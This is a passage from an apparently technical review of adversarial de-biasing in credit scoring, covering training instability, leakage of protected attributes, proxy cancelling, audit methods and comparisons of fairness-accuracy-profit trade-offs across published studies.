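The extragradient method can break the cycle by changing how the models take their steps. Each model takes a trial step, then returns to its previous position and moves using the gradients computed at the trial position. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) traces the method to Korpelevich, who introduced it in 1976 and proved that it converges in games like this one. The table shows the distance from the solution after 100 steps with η = 0.1, starting from a distance of 1.

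| Update | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Both models update at once | 1.64 |
| The models take turns | Between 0.97 and 1.03 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 |

Optimistic gradient methods achieve something similar without the trial step by using the previous gradient to anticipate the next one. *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (De Montbrun and Renault, 2022) proves that, with suitable step sizes, these methods approach a solution exponentially fast in every zero-sum bilinear game, where the objective is linear in each player's weights.

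Credit models are less prone to cycling than this toy game. The predictor's own loss pulls w towards its most accurate value, and the adversary's logarithmic loss penalises overconfidence, which limits u. With small enough steps, these forces can be enough to make ordinary gradient descent converge. In *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods*, Azizian, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2019) studied games ranging from those with strong forces of this kind to those with none, and found that extragradient can be much faster than ordinary gradient descent. Their guarantees for the whole of training apply only to well-behaved games, and games between neural networks generally are not well behaved.

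### How unstable is it in practice?

Zhang and colleagues call their method "hard to get right and often touchy" and warn that the wrong settings make it diverge quickly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, compared an adversarial method with two direct penalties on the Adult census data, with gender as the protected attribute. The parity gap below is the percentage-point difference between the sexes in the rate of favourable predictions. The equal-opportunity gap is the same difference among people who actually had high incomes.

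| Method | Accuracy | AUC | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No de-biasing | 85.6% | 0.908 | 16.5 ± 0.9 | 8.4 ± 3.2 |
| Adversary | 81.6% | 0.831 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Penalty on the difference in average scores | 82.4% | 0.869 | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty | 83.0% | 0.908 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 2.4 ± 1.2 |

On average, the adversarial method lost 4 points of accuracy and left the parity gap almost unchanged. With a spread of 7.5 points, a single run could look either successful or disastrous. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty compares the score distributions of the two groups with a fixed formula. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. There is no second model to train, so the cycle described above cannot occur.

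This comparison probably overstates the difference. The adversarial method that Liu and colleagues tested comes from a different paper than the 2018 algorithm. They tried only ten penalties for that method, from 0.5 to 3.5, but 15 for their own, from a millionth to 150. Their own method was also sensitive to the kernel bandwidth, which determines how close two scores must be to count as similar. In a separate test, every bandwidth that kept accuracy above 80 percent left a parity gap of 16 to 22 points, no better than the adversarial method's average gap. The results are good evidence that adversarial training can fail badly, but weaker evidence that this replacement is reliable.

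Other proposals keep the adversary but try to make training more stable. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, replaced gradient descent with Runge–Kutta methods, which combine gradients from several trial points in each step. Performance improved by up to 3.5 percent in less than half the iterations, but the task was transferring a model between datasets, so the result may not carry over to credit. *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) measures the fairness gap after each pass through the data and adjusts the penalty in proportion. It also uses a type of network whose gradients change less abruptly.

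Another option is to add a direct penalty as a backstop. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (2025) warns that a retailer whose training fails to converge could break rules on group fairness, so it also penalises differences in average price between groups. *FairITR* (2026), on rules for assigning treatments to individuals, penalises the covariance between the model's output and the protected attribute. For two groups, that covariance is the difference in average output multiplied by each group's share of the population, so this method also penalises unequal averages.

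Equal average scores are easier to enforce than independence, but they guarantee less. If everyone in Group A scores 0.7, while half of Group B scores 0.5 and half 0.9, both groups average 0.7. A lender with a cutoff of 0.8 would approve half of Group B and nobody in Group A.

### When the adversary looks beaten

Even an adversary that has trained perfectly can give false reassurance if the lender judges it by accuracy. Suppose 80 percent of applicants belong to Group A and 20 percent to Group B, and the lender approves 60 percent of Group A and 40 percent of Group B. For every 100 applicants, the decisions are:

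| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Group B | 8 | 12 | 20 |

Group A is the majority among both approved and rejected applicants, so the most accurate adversary predicts Group A for everyone. Its accuracy is 80 percent, the same as it would be without seeing the decisions. Yet the approval ratio is 0.67, well below the usual warning level of 0.8. The lender could reject everyone in Group B without changing the adversary's accuracy, because Group A would still make up 32 of the 52 rejections.

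Logarithmic loss does reflect the disparity, because the probability of belonging to Group A is 86 percent for approved applicants and 73 percent for rejected ones. But with base-2 logarithms, the adversary's best loss falls only from 0.722 bits without the decisions to 0.703 bits with them, a drop of less than 3 percent. Someone watching the loss during training could easily mistake that for random variation.

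For small gaps, the information shrinks roughly with the square of the gap. If the lender approved 58 percent of Group A and 48 percent of Group B, the gap would halve to 10 points, but the information would fall by three quarters, to less than 0.005 bits. The penalty on the predictor therefore fades quickly as the approval rates get closer, so a moderate λ may leave a gap that matters to applicants.

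Giving the two groups equal weight makes the disparity easier to see. An adversary that guesses group A for approved applicants and group B for rejected ones is then right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

### Leakage

An adversary can also fail because it is too weak or poorly trained. Its loss is then higher than H(Z | S), so H(Z) − L_A underestimates the mutual information. The predictor can reduce that estimate to zero while the true value stays high. Leakage is the remaining information that a newly trained model can still recover.

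Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured leakage in models trained on tweets. They had credit ratings in mind as one application but found no suitable public data. One network turned each tweet into a list of numbers, and a second used the list to predict whether the tweet was positive or negative. An adversary tried to predict the author's race from the same list. Half the tweets came from each racial group, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

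After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0 percent, about what guessing would achieve. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the first network and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the same data. It reached 56.0 percent, and 59.7 percent on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Accuracy was 64.5 percent when no adversary had been used, so adversarial training had removed some of the information but far from all of it. The same pattern appeared for gender and age.

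A classifier identical to the adversary could still beat it, because the adversary trains against a network that keeps changing, while the new classifier trains on a fixed one. The game w·u shows how the adversary's performance at a single moment can mislead. The adversary gains nothing when u = 0, yet w is far from zero at that point in the cycle, so the score reveals a great deal that the adversary is only about to learn how to use.

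Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once, but these changes helped only sometimes. In the race experiment, five adversaries reduced leakage from 56.0 to 54.8 percent, but they could not train the main task with ten. When they made race correlate with the sentiment of the tweets, as it might correlate with repayment in lending, larger adversaries left more leakage than the standard one. They concluded that an adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" without a test by a separate classifier.

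In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) also found leakage in financial data. They applied an earlier adversarial method to the 1,000 borrowers in the German credit dataset, with age divided into two groups. A new classifier identified the age group of 81.1 percent of borrowers, compared with 72.5 percent for always guessing the larger group. The de-biased model predicted credit risk no better than a model that gave everyone the same answer. On the Adult data, a new classifier identified gender 88.8 percent of the time, compared with 67.5 percent for always guessing the larger group.

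Moyer and colleagues' alternative minimises an upper bound on the mutual information, whereas an adversary provides only a lower bound. It compresses each record as much as possible, then reconstructs it with the protected attribute supplied separately, so the compressed version doesn't have to contain the attribute. This reduced the new classifier's accuracy at predicting the protected attribute to 69.8 percent on the German data and 77.6 percent on Adult, and slightly improved predictions on the main task in both. The German dataset is too small to distinguish the methods reliably, and considerable leakage remained on Adult.

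Later work tested adversaries that differed from those used in training. In *Fair Normalizing Flows*, Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) compared their own method with three adversarial methods on the Adult data. They attacked one of the three, LAFTR by Madras and colleagues, with a larger network than the one it had trained against, and attacked the other two after simple processing of the representation.

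| Method | Accuracy on income | Sex recovered by the training type of adversary | Sex recovered by a different adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% |
| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | 84.4% | – | 59.6% |

MaxEnt-ARL looked perfect against the type of adversary it had trained with but was the worst of the four against a different type. Balunović and colleagues also built an artificial problem with a perfectly fair and accurate solution, but adversarial training from 100 random starting points rarely found it.

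Fair Normalizing Flows puts an upper limit on any adversary's accuracy, which was 61.1 percent in this experiment. It uses reversible transformations, so one can calculate how likely each output is for each group, and from that how well the best adversary would do. The limit is only as reliable as the estimates of how the original data are distributed in each group. The method also applies a different transformation to each group, so a lender would need to know every applicant's protected attribute when making a decision, which adversarial de-biasing does not require.

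All three studies measured leakage from an inner layer of the model, or from a representation meant for reuse. Such leakage matters if a lender uses the same layer in several models, or retrains the part that turns it into a score, but it does not show that the score itself leaks. For example, a layer might contain one number that records the applicant's district and another that records payment history. If only district is related to group, and the final step gives it a weight of zero, the score does not leak even though the layer does.

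The 2018 method attaches the adversary to the score, so these leakage figures do not apply to it directly. Its adversary can still be too weak or lag behind the predictor, but the problem is easier to detect because a score is a single number whose distribution can be compared between groups, while an inner layer may hold hundreds of numbers that encode group membership in complicated ways.

### What a sound audit measures

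An auditor should ignore the training adversary's results and start by testing the finished predictor on borrowers who were not in either model's training data. For demographic parity, the most direct test compares approval rates at the lender's actual cutoff. Comparing them at other cutoffs shows whether the result would hold if the lender changed its policy. For equalized odds, the auditor makes the same comparisons separately among borrowers who repaid and borrowers who defaulted.

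The auditor can measure leakage in the score by sorting borrowers into narrow score bands and comparing how common each band is in the two groups. With the groups weighted equally, the best adversary guesses the group in which the borrower's band is more common. Balunović and colleagues show that its accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the largest difference in approval rates between the groups that any yes-or-no rule based on the score could produce. An accuracy of 52.5 percent means that Δ is 0.05, so approval rates cannot differ by more than 5 percentage points at any cutoff. Treating the decision as the score in the 80/20 example gives a Δ of 0.20 and an accuracy of 60 percent.

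An inner layer has too many dimensions for this, so the auditor has to train new classifiers on it, preferably of several types and sizes. The auditor should compare their log loss with that of a baseline that ignores the layer, and report their accuracy with the groups weighted equally. The highest leakage found is only a lower bound, since another classifier might recover more.

Sample size limits what any of these tests can establish. For a rule fixed in advance, such as a particular cutoff, a conservative formula from Balunović and colleagues requires about 3,500 people from each group to estimate the difference to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. Less conservative formulas require fewer people, but small groups may still not have enough.

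The results also apply only to the model the auditor tested. Retraining from a different random starting point can produce a very different gap, as the spread in Liu and colleagues' results shows. A lender that retrains its model therefore has to repeat the audit, and a developer who wants to show that the method itself works should report every run, including the failures.

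## What happens to variables that stand in for race, gender or age?

Adversarial de-biasing leaves proxies for race, gender or age in the model. Training either shrinks a proxy's weight or uses one proxy to cancel another's effect, depending on which other variables the predictor can use. Cancelling preserves more accuracy, but it can make a borrower's score depend on facts that have nothing to do with repayment.

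### Cancelling the group difference

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated cancelling on invented data, restated here in lending terms. Each borrower belongs to Group A (r = 1) or Group B (r = 0) with equal probability. Financial strength, v, averages 1 in Group A and 0 in Group B. The lender can't observe v but has a noisy measurement of it, u. The borrower repays if a second noisy measurement of v, called w, is above zero. Financial strength has a variance of 1 within each group, and so does the noise in each measurement.

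An ordinary logistic regression on u and r learns a weighted sum of about 0.7u + 0.7r, which it converts into a probability. The two weights are equal because u and r are equally informative about v. With an adversary enforcing demographic parity, the predictor instead learns about 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. Since u is 1 higher on average in Group A, u − r has the same distribution in both groups, so the score carries no information about group.

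| Score for an applicant with u = 1 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| De-biased model | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The de-biased model gives the Group B applicant the higher score, although the Group A applicant is more likely to repay. The model effectively compares each applicant with their own group, and u = 1 is average for Group A but above average for Group B. Within each group, a higher u still means a higher score.

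### When the lender withholds group

A lender usually has to leave r out of the inputs. If u is the only input, a logistic regression achieves parity only if the weight on u is zero, because any other weight carries the difference in u between the groups into the scores. With a weight of zero, everyone's score is the overall repayment rate, 0.63. Without an adversary, the weight would be about 0.75. In practice, an adversary with a moderate penalty may leave the weight somewhere between zero and 0.75, which is what it means to say that the method shrinks proxies.

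Suppose the model also has an input p that is a pure proxy. It equals r plus noise with a variance of 1 in both groups, so it carries no information about repayment beyond what it reveals about group. With a weight of b on u and c on p, the average weighted sum differs between the groups by b + c, so parity requires c = −b. The most accurate model that meets this condition is about 0.4u − 0.4p + 0.6. Adversarial training therefore makes the weight on p negative, whereas an ordinary model would give p a small positive weight because a high p suggests Group A, which repays more often.

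Two applicants from Group B might both have u = 1, one with p = 0, which is typical of the group, and the other with p = 2.

| | p = 0 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of repayment, given u and group | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Best prediction from u and p | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| De-biased score | 0.73 | 0.55 |

With a cutoff of 0.65, the de-biased model approves the first applicant and rejects the second. They belong to the same group and are equally likely to repay, but the second looks more like a member of Group A, so the model subtracts more from their score.

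A weaker proxy adds more noise to the scores. If the average of p differed between the groups by only 0.5, its weight would have to be twice as large as the weight on u. More proxies help because the predictor can spread the offset across them. With four pure proxies like p, each with independent noise, it can raise the weight on u from about 0.4 to about 0.5. If p were noisier in one group than in the other, u − p would have equal averages but unequal spreads, and only an adversary flexible enough to detect the difference in spread would penalize the predictor.

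### The objection from unequal treatment

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that this kind of cancelling undermines the reason for withholding the protected attribute. Their argument applies to any method that uses the attribute in training but not when scoring applicants, including adversarial de-biasing. In their experiments, they used a different method of this type, which limits the correlation between the attribute and the model's output.

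Hardt and colleagues had already noted that a rule that doesn't take group membership as an input can match one that does when the other inputs fully reveal it. If some function of those inputs equals the group attribute, a flexible model can use that function instead and apply a different standard to each group. Lipton and colleagues see no reason why this should be less legally suspect than using the attribute openly.

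When the inputs only partly reveal which group people belong to, the model applies each group's standard to some people outside that group. Lipton and colleagues created a synthetic hiring dataset in which employers had hired on work experience alone. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, and women had longer hair. Training a model for parity nearly equalised the hiring rates by rewarding long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost offers because their hair was short, while several less experienced men with long hair gained them.

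Lipton and colleagues found the same pattern in records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme. The real admission rates for men and women were nearly equal, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other inputs predicted gender only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59. Even so, five of the 43 people whom the parity method newly rejected were women, all with inputs more typical of men.

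Their alternative is to predict repayment as accurately as possible, using group as an input, and then set a separate cutoff for each group. For any pair of approval rates, the most accurate choice is to approve the people in each group who are most likely to repay. A model that doesn't know the group can at best match this choice. Wherever it differs, it approves someone less likely to repay in place of someone more likely. Separate cutoffs also preserve the ranking within each group, and a lender can set them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses an approval.

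The measured advantage of separate cutoffs varied. In the admissions data, the parity method could raise the ratio of women's to men's admission rates only from 0.71 to 0.78. Separate cutoffs did barely better at the same accuracy, but could bring the ratio close to 1 by giving up less than one more percentage point of accuracy. On the Taiwanese credit-card data, the parity method lowered accuracy from 82 to 74 percent and the ratio of predicted defaults from 0.88 to 0.85. Lipton and colleagues attribute such failures to that method's approximations, so the credit result is weak evidence about adversarial training.

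### How strong is the objection?

One reply is that ordinary models also score people by whom they resemble. In the table above, the best prediction from u and p already favours the second applicant by 5 points for a reason unrelated to their own ability to repay. De-biasing reverses this error but enlarges it to 18 points, and the person it harms belongs to the group the method is supposed to help.

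Lenders can also exclude inputs as irrelevant as hair length. This helps, but the model can no longer use those inputs to offset group differences in its predictions, so accuracy falls. Lipton and colleagues point out that developers have an incentive to do the opposite, because adding inputs that predict group but not the outcome improves the trade-off between accuracy and parity. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such de-biasing methods ignore what caused the disparity, and that the incentives they create once in use could worsen the injustice they are meant to correct.

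The case for separate treatment also has limits. Separate cutoffs raise the problem of disparate treatment, and the proof assumes complete knowledge of how inputs, group and repayment are related. In *To Split or Not to Split*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) compared a separate model for each group with a single model that ignores group, and found that separate models are not necessarily better when data is limited. A small group may have too few past loans to train on.

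In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) used photographs of celebrities to test whether networks infer a person's group in order to meet a parity target. They trained networks to predict one trait, such as whether the person was smiling, while penalising the gap in predictions between two groups. In 71 of 72 experiments, a heavier penalty tended to make group easier to recover from the network's last layer.

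Lohaus and colleagues then trained a network with a second output that predicted gender. Adding a multiple of that output to the ordinary score matched the de-biased network's decisions about as closely as a retrained copy of the de-biased network did. When they replaced each person's predicted gender with a typical value for the other gender, up to 30 percent of decisions changed, compared with about 7 percent after retraining from a different random start.

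The effect is probably smaller in lending, because photographs reveal gender almost perfectly and credit files do not. Lohaus and colleagues did not test adversarial training, and they don't expect the same result from methods that remove group information from the last layer. They leave open whether the earlier layers of such networks still encode group. The 2018 method is more exposed to the effect, because its adversary receives only the score. A network could hold u and p separately in its last layer and subtract one from the other only in the final step, so group could be partly recovered from that layer.

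A lender might predict each applicant's group and make the score independent of that prediction. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) shows that this does not generally produce demographic parity between the true groups. An adversary trained on true group membership avoids this problem because it penalises any remaining difference between the true groups.

### What equalized odds permits

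An equalized-odds adversary penalises a score only for information about group that the true outcome doesn't already provide. In the toy data, 76 percent of Group A and 50 percent of Group B repay. A score that predicts repayment can reflect some of that difference without helping the adversary predict group.

The average of u differs between the groups by 1 overall, but by only 0.72 among people who repay and 0.65 among people who default. To equalise average scores, the weight on p therefore has to be −0.72 times the weight on u among repayers and −0.65 times among defaulters. No single weight achieves both, but about −0.7 times the weight on u comes close. This is a smaller offset than parity requires, which is −1 times the weight on u.

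Equalized odds reduces the cancelling but doesn't end it, and the applicant with p = 2 still loses points for an irrelevant fact. If u is the only input, a logistic regression has to give it a weight of zero under either parity or equalized odds. The two criteria differ most for an input related to group only through repayment. Parity penalises using that input, but equalized odds does not. Lipton and colleagues note that their results do not directly apply to equal opportunity.

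### Which inputs are likely proxies?

Address is the standard example of a variable that stands in for race. Kumar and colleagues connect it to redlining, the illegal practice of using postal codes to discriminate by race. The lending company Upstart gives the same example in *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models*. Neither passage measures how well an address predicts a borrower's race. In *Creating Provably Unbiased Machine Learning Models*, Breeden and Leonova (2021) matched 146,500 credit-card accounts, mostly subprime, to census data by postal code. They found that the ethnic make-up of an area was correlated with its borrowers' credit scores, interest rates and credit limits. Most of the correlations were statistically significant but weak. Because they describe neighbourhoods, they may understate or overstate the link for individuals.

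The evidence on schooling comes from census data rather than loan data. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) examined Californian records in which 11.7 percent of all people, but at least 29 percent of those without a high-school diploma, were classed as "some other race alone". Removing schooling from a model that predicted income lowered its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma works for Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

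Ordinary credit records seem to contain weaker proxies for race. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) examined 312 variables from a US credit bureau. Most had little or no correlation with race, and none was highly correlated with it. In the comparison of Black and non-Hispanic white borrowers, the variables most correlated with both race and repayment described payment history.

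The Federal Reserve concluded that the variables in its credit model did not serve as proxies for race, ethnicity or sex. It tested whether a variable's weight changed when the model was estimated with the demographic characteristic held constant. Payment history can pass that test because it predicts repayment within each racial group. A parity adversary is stricter because it penalises any difference in scores by race, even if the difference comes entirely from payment history.

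Occupation can be a proxy for gender because many occupations employ mostly men or mostly women, but retail accounts are a better-documented example. In the Federal Reserve's data, several variables about department-store and other retail accounts had correlations above 0.2 with sex and almost none with repayment, which makes them close to the pure proxy p. Using them would do little to improve a model's accuracy, but training with a parity adversary could lead the model to use them anyway.

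In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) tried to predict gender from the other inputs in the Taiwanese credit-card data. Their best AUC was 0.65, much too low to identify gender reliably. Age and marital status contributed most among the demographic inputs, and credit limit and the latest bill contributed most among the financial ones.

The evidence is strongest for length of credit history, which stands in for age because young people cannot have long histories. When the Federal Reserve dropped the average age of a person's accounts from its model for borrowers with clean records, the mean score of people under 30 rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. The gap between them and people aged 62 or over shrank by about a quarter. Recent immigrants, who often have short US credit histories whatever their age, gained 6.7 points.

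Dropping account age from the model narrows the gap between older and younger people's scores, but correcting for its role as a proxy for age would widen it. The Federal Reserve found that the model's limited proxies for age slightly lowered older people's scores, so holding age constant would raise them. A parity adversary would push the model toward a narrower gap in either case.

Breeden and Leonova first predict default from protected information alone, then keep that prediction fixed while fitting the permitted inputs. When scoring applicants, they replace the first prediction with a constant. Because the first prediction already accounts for protected information during fitting, using the permitted inputs as proxies for it does little to improve the fit. In the toy data, u would keep most of its weight, and no input would need a negative weight to cancel it. But Group A would still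 score higher on average, so the method does not produce demographic parity. Accuracy fell only slightly in their test, which used neighbourhood averages, but they expect a larger loss with borrowers' actual demographics.

### Proxies that no single input reveals

Inputs that look harmless separately can reveal a person's group when combined. Suppose half of each group has a store card and half has a car loan. In Group A, 80 percent of people have both or neither, and in Group B, 80 percent have exactly one. Knowing only whether someone has the card, or only whether they have the loan, doesn't help predict their group. Knowing the two together, one can guess Group A for people with both or neither and Group B for everyone else, and be right for 80 percent of people.

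Inputs can stand in for race, gender or age in combination even when none does so alone. A logistic regression that weights each input separately cannot use such a combination, but a decision tree can find it with two splits. Screening inputs one by one would miss it. Adversarial training doesn't require anyone to identify the combination in advance, because the adversary responds to the model's score. This is an advantage over deleting a list of suspected proxies, especially since Black and Bogen (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, found from 35 interviews that lenders' tests for discrimination vary widely.

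An input can also reveal group membership for only a few people. In one of Sharma's simulations, 20 percent of the population belonged to the group. One rare input value occurred in 1 percent of people, about 92 percent of whom were in the group. Predicting group membership from that input gave an AUC of only 0.51, and the mutual information was 0.014, less than 3 percent of the initial uncertainty about group membership. An adversary trained on average loss could easily fail to detect a link confined to so few people.

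Sharma's test instead looks for the value or range where group membership is most concentrated. It adjusts for group size by comparing the odds of membership there with the odds in the whole population. A fixed threshold of 95 percent membership would require the odds to rise 19-fold for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614-fold for one that makes up 3 percent. Setting the threshold on the rise in odds applies the same standard to both. On census data, the test flagged "husband" and "wife" as proxies for sex. It also flagged birth in China, India or Vietnam as a proxy for race, although birth in the United States had higher mutual information with the same racial category.

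Instead of deleting a flagged input, Sharma adds a correction to it, calculated from the applicant's other inputs. This is cancelling again, applied to one input before it reaches the credit model, and it depends on the other inputs together revealing the applicant's group. In the schooling example, a neural network's corrections preserved between 51 and 89 percent of the accuracy that deletion would have lost, depending on how much proxy information they removed. The method does not address combinations of inputs that reveal group even though each input passes the test on its own.

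### Can feature attributions trace a proxy?

SHAP values are a common way to explain a model's output. They divide the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou (2020), in *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning*, built them into training. The three worked for Experian, a credit bureau. In each round of boosting, their first method fits a simple model, playing the role of an outside auditor, that predicts the score from the protected attribute alone:

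score ≈ βZ + α.

The SHAP value of Z for borrower i is β(zᵢ − the average of Z), and training penalises the sum of the squares of these values. With two groups, β is the difference between their average scores, so the sum is β² times a constant that depends on group sizes. The method therefore penalises a difference in average scores between groups, which is weaker than enforcing parity. It doesn't identify or penalise any particular proxy.

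Hickey and colleagues tested this on about 72,000 bank customers, with people over 50 as the disadvantaged group and an approval cutoff of 0.85. At a high penalty, the gap in approval rates disappeared because every score rose above the cutoff. Accuracy rose from 74 to 84 percent, since approving everyone is correct for every customer who repays, but the AUC fell by about 0.07. A lower penalty left a gap of 3.5 percentage points and reduced the AUC by 0.06.

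The second method gives more weight in training to good borrowers whose group membership lowers their predicted score. At a low penalty, it halved the approval gap with almost no change in AUC. At high penalties, it eliminated the gap by pushing every score below the cutoff.

Attributions can also mislead a search for proxies. Navya and colleagues used SHAP values to find which inputs helped a separate model predict gender. This shows which inputs carry gender information, but it doesn't establish that the credit score uses that information, and the credit models came close to parity on standard measures. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) discusses a simpler measure, the extra variation in repayment that a model explains when race is added. It warns that such measures can be inaccurate. For example, if a model's inputs already reveal race completely, adding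 race changes nothing, and the model appears to contain no proxies.

Cancelling makes attributions even harder to interpret. In the de-biased toy model, the second applicant's weighted sum gains 0.2 from u and loses 0.6 from p, compared with the average applicant. The negative weight on p keeps the two groups' scores equal, but an auditor who knows that p is correlated with group might conclude that p causes the bias and delete it. Deleting p without changing the rest of the model would leave u with its weight of 0.4 and restore Group A's advantage.

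## How well does it work on credit data, and what does it cost?

In most trials on credit data, adversarial de-biasing narrows the gap between groups and lowers AUC only slightly. Its effect on profit is less certain, and simpler methods often do as well or better.

### The cost that no method can avoid

Demographic parity forces a lender to make mistakes whenever two groups default at different rates. Suppose 10 percent of Group A and 20 percent of Group B will default, and the lender knows exactly who they are. It would like to reject only those people, but parity requires one rejection rate, x, for both groups. If x is higher than a group's default rate, the lender has to reject people who would repay. If x is lower, it has to lend to people who will default. Each group's error rate is therefore at least the distance between x and its default rate, and the two error rates add up to at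 least

|x − 0.10| + |x − 0.20| ≥ 0.10.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, under demographic parity, the groups' error rates must sum to at least the difference in their default rates, however good the model is.

The table applies this to 100 people in each group. As before, a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, and profit is in units of one repaid loan.

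| Rejection rate | Good applicants rejected | Defaulters approved | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in both groups | 0 | 10 | 130 |
| 15% in both groups | 5 | 5 | 145 |
| 20% in both groups | 10 | 0 | 160 |
| 10% in A, 20% in B (no parity) | 0 | 0 | 170 |

All three parity policies make 10 errors, but they cost between 6 and 24 percent of the profit. The cheapest rejects 10 more people in Group A, which doesn't help Group B.

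The bound applies to the sum of the two groups' error rates, not to the total number of errors. If Group B made up only a tenth of applicants, a lender could reject 10 percent of each group and be wrong about just 1 percent of all applicants. The bound is also a minimum, and real credit models already exceed it. Approving everyone satisfies parity with error rates of 10 and 20 percent, which add up to three times the minimum. A lender with an imperfect model may therefore be able to reach parity with few extra errors.

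The bound does not apply to equalized odds, which allows approval rates to differ between groups when repayment rates do. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly could therefore satisfy it without making any errors. When predictions are imperfect, the criterion still costs lenders money, as the FICO results of Hardt and colleagues showed.

### Eight methods on seven datasets

Kozodoi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on credit data. Their seven datasets range from 1,000 German borrowers to 307,511 customers of the lender Home Credit, with default rates from 4 to 33 percent. The protected group was applicants under 25, who made up 2 to 20 percent of each dataset.

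The study used 60 percent of each dataset for training and 40 percent for testing, and fitted every method five times on different parts of the training data. The baseline was an average over four ordinary types of model: logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees. Fixes applied before or after training used the same four types. Adversarial de-biasing and the other methods that act during training each used their own model.

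The study measures profit per euro lent. A repaid loan earns 26.64 cents. A default has a 55 percent chance of costing nothing, a 10 percent chance of costing the whole loan, and otherwise costs some amount in between. The average loss from a default is 27.5 cents. The formula also deducts 26.64 cents for every good applicant the lender rejects.

In the table below, the parity gap is the difference in approval rates between younger and older applicants. The equalized-odds gap is the average of two such differences, one among repayers and one among defaulters. Positive numbers in the last two columns mean the gap shrank.

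| Method | AUC | Profit | Reduction in parity gap | Reduction in equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | −3.19% | −23.04% | 66.00% | 61.24% |
| Disparate impact remover | +0.82% | −10.60% | 5.33% | 4.50% |
| Prejudice remover | +0.37% | −4.28% | 11.51% | 9.41% |
| Adversarial de-biasing | −0.21% | −13.90% | 9.38% | 2.98% |
| Meta fair algorithm | −2.98% | −7.25% | −7.49% | −20.88% |
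| Reject-option classification | −8.64% | −30.71% | 74.80% | 74.55% |
| Equalized odds processor | −16.22% | −59.73% | 25.83% | −11.08% |
| Platt scaling | −0.45% | −26.98% | −85.28% | −108.45% |

The prejudice remover did better than the adversary in all four columns. It has a similar aim, penalizing mutual information between the prediction and the protected attribute, but it computes the penalty from a formula and needs no second model.

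Reweighing and reject-option classification reduced the gaps far more, but at a much higher cost. Reject-option classification works on a finished model. Among applicants whose scores are closest to 0.5, it approves those from the disadvantaged group and rejects the others, so the lender has to use each applicant's group when it decides. Platt scaling, which recalibrates the score separately in each group, roughly doubled both gaps. This fits the conflict between calibration and the other two criteria.

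The adversary was trained to reduce the equalized-odds gap, but it reduced the parity gap more. In this study, models with a larger gap on one measure tended to have a larger gap on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

The modest gains may be largely due to the penalty settings. Kozodoi and colleagues tried only three penalties for the adversary, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and kept whichever gave the most profit. Zhang and colleagues used a schedule that starts at 1 and rises. A lender that chooses a light penalty because it is profitable should expect a small improvement in fairness, so these results are weak evidence of how a heavier penalty would affect fairness or profit.

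Kozodoi and colleagues also looked for the best trade-offs across all methods. Getting the equalized-odds gap below 20 percentage points cost an average of 4.91 percent of profit, while eliminating it cost more than 35 percent. They picked these trade-offs using the test data, so a lender that had to choose a model in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

### How profit can fall while AUC barely moves

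AUC counts every pair of a good borrower and a defaulter equally, wherever they are in the ranking, but profit at a given cutoff depends only on who is above it.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay and 200 would default. It approves 600 of them, including 60 future defaulters. With the same costs as before, the profit is 540 − 240 = 300. Suppose de-biasing then makes ten repayers just above the cutoff trade places with ten defaulters just below it. The profit falls to 530 − 280 = 250, a loss of 17 percent. But AUC falls by only 0.0006, because 100 of the 160,000 pairs of a repayer and a defaulter have changed order.

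Kozodoi and colleagues deduct missed interest from profit, which makes the percentages larger still because they are dividing by a smaller number. Profit from the ordinary models in their study ranged from 1.4 to 6.6 cents per euro, so a change of half a cent could be 8 to 36 percent of profit.

### What the individual datasets show

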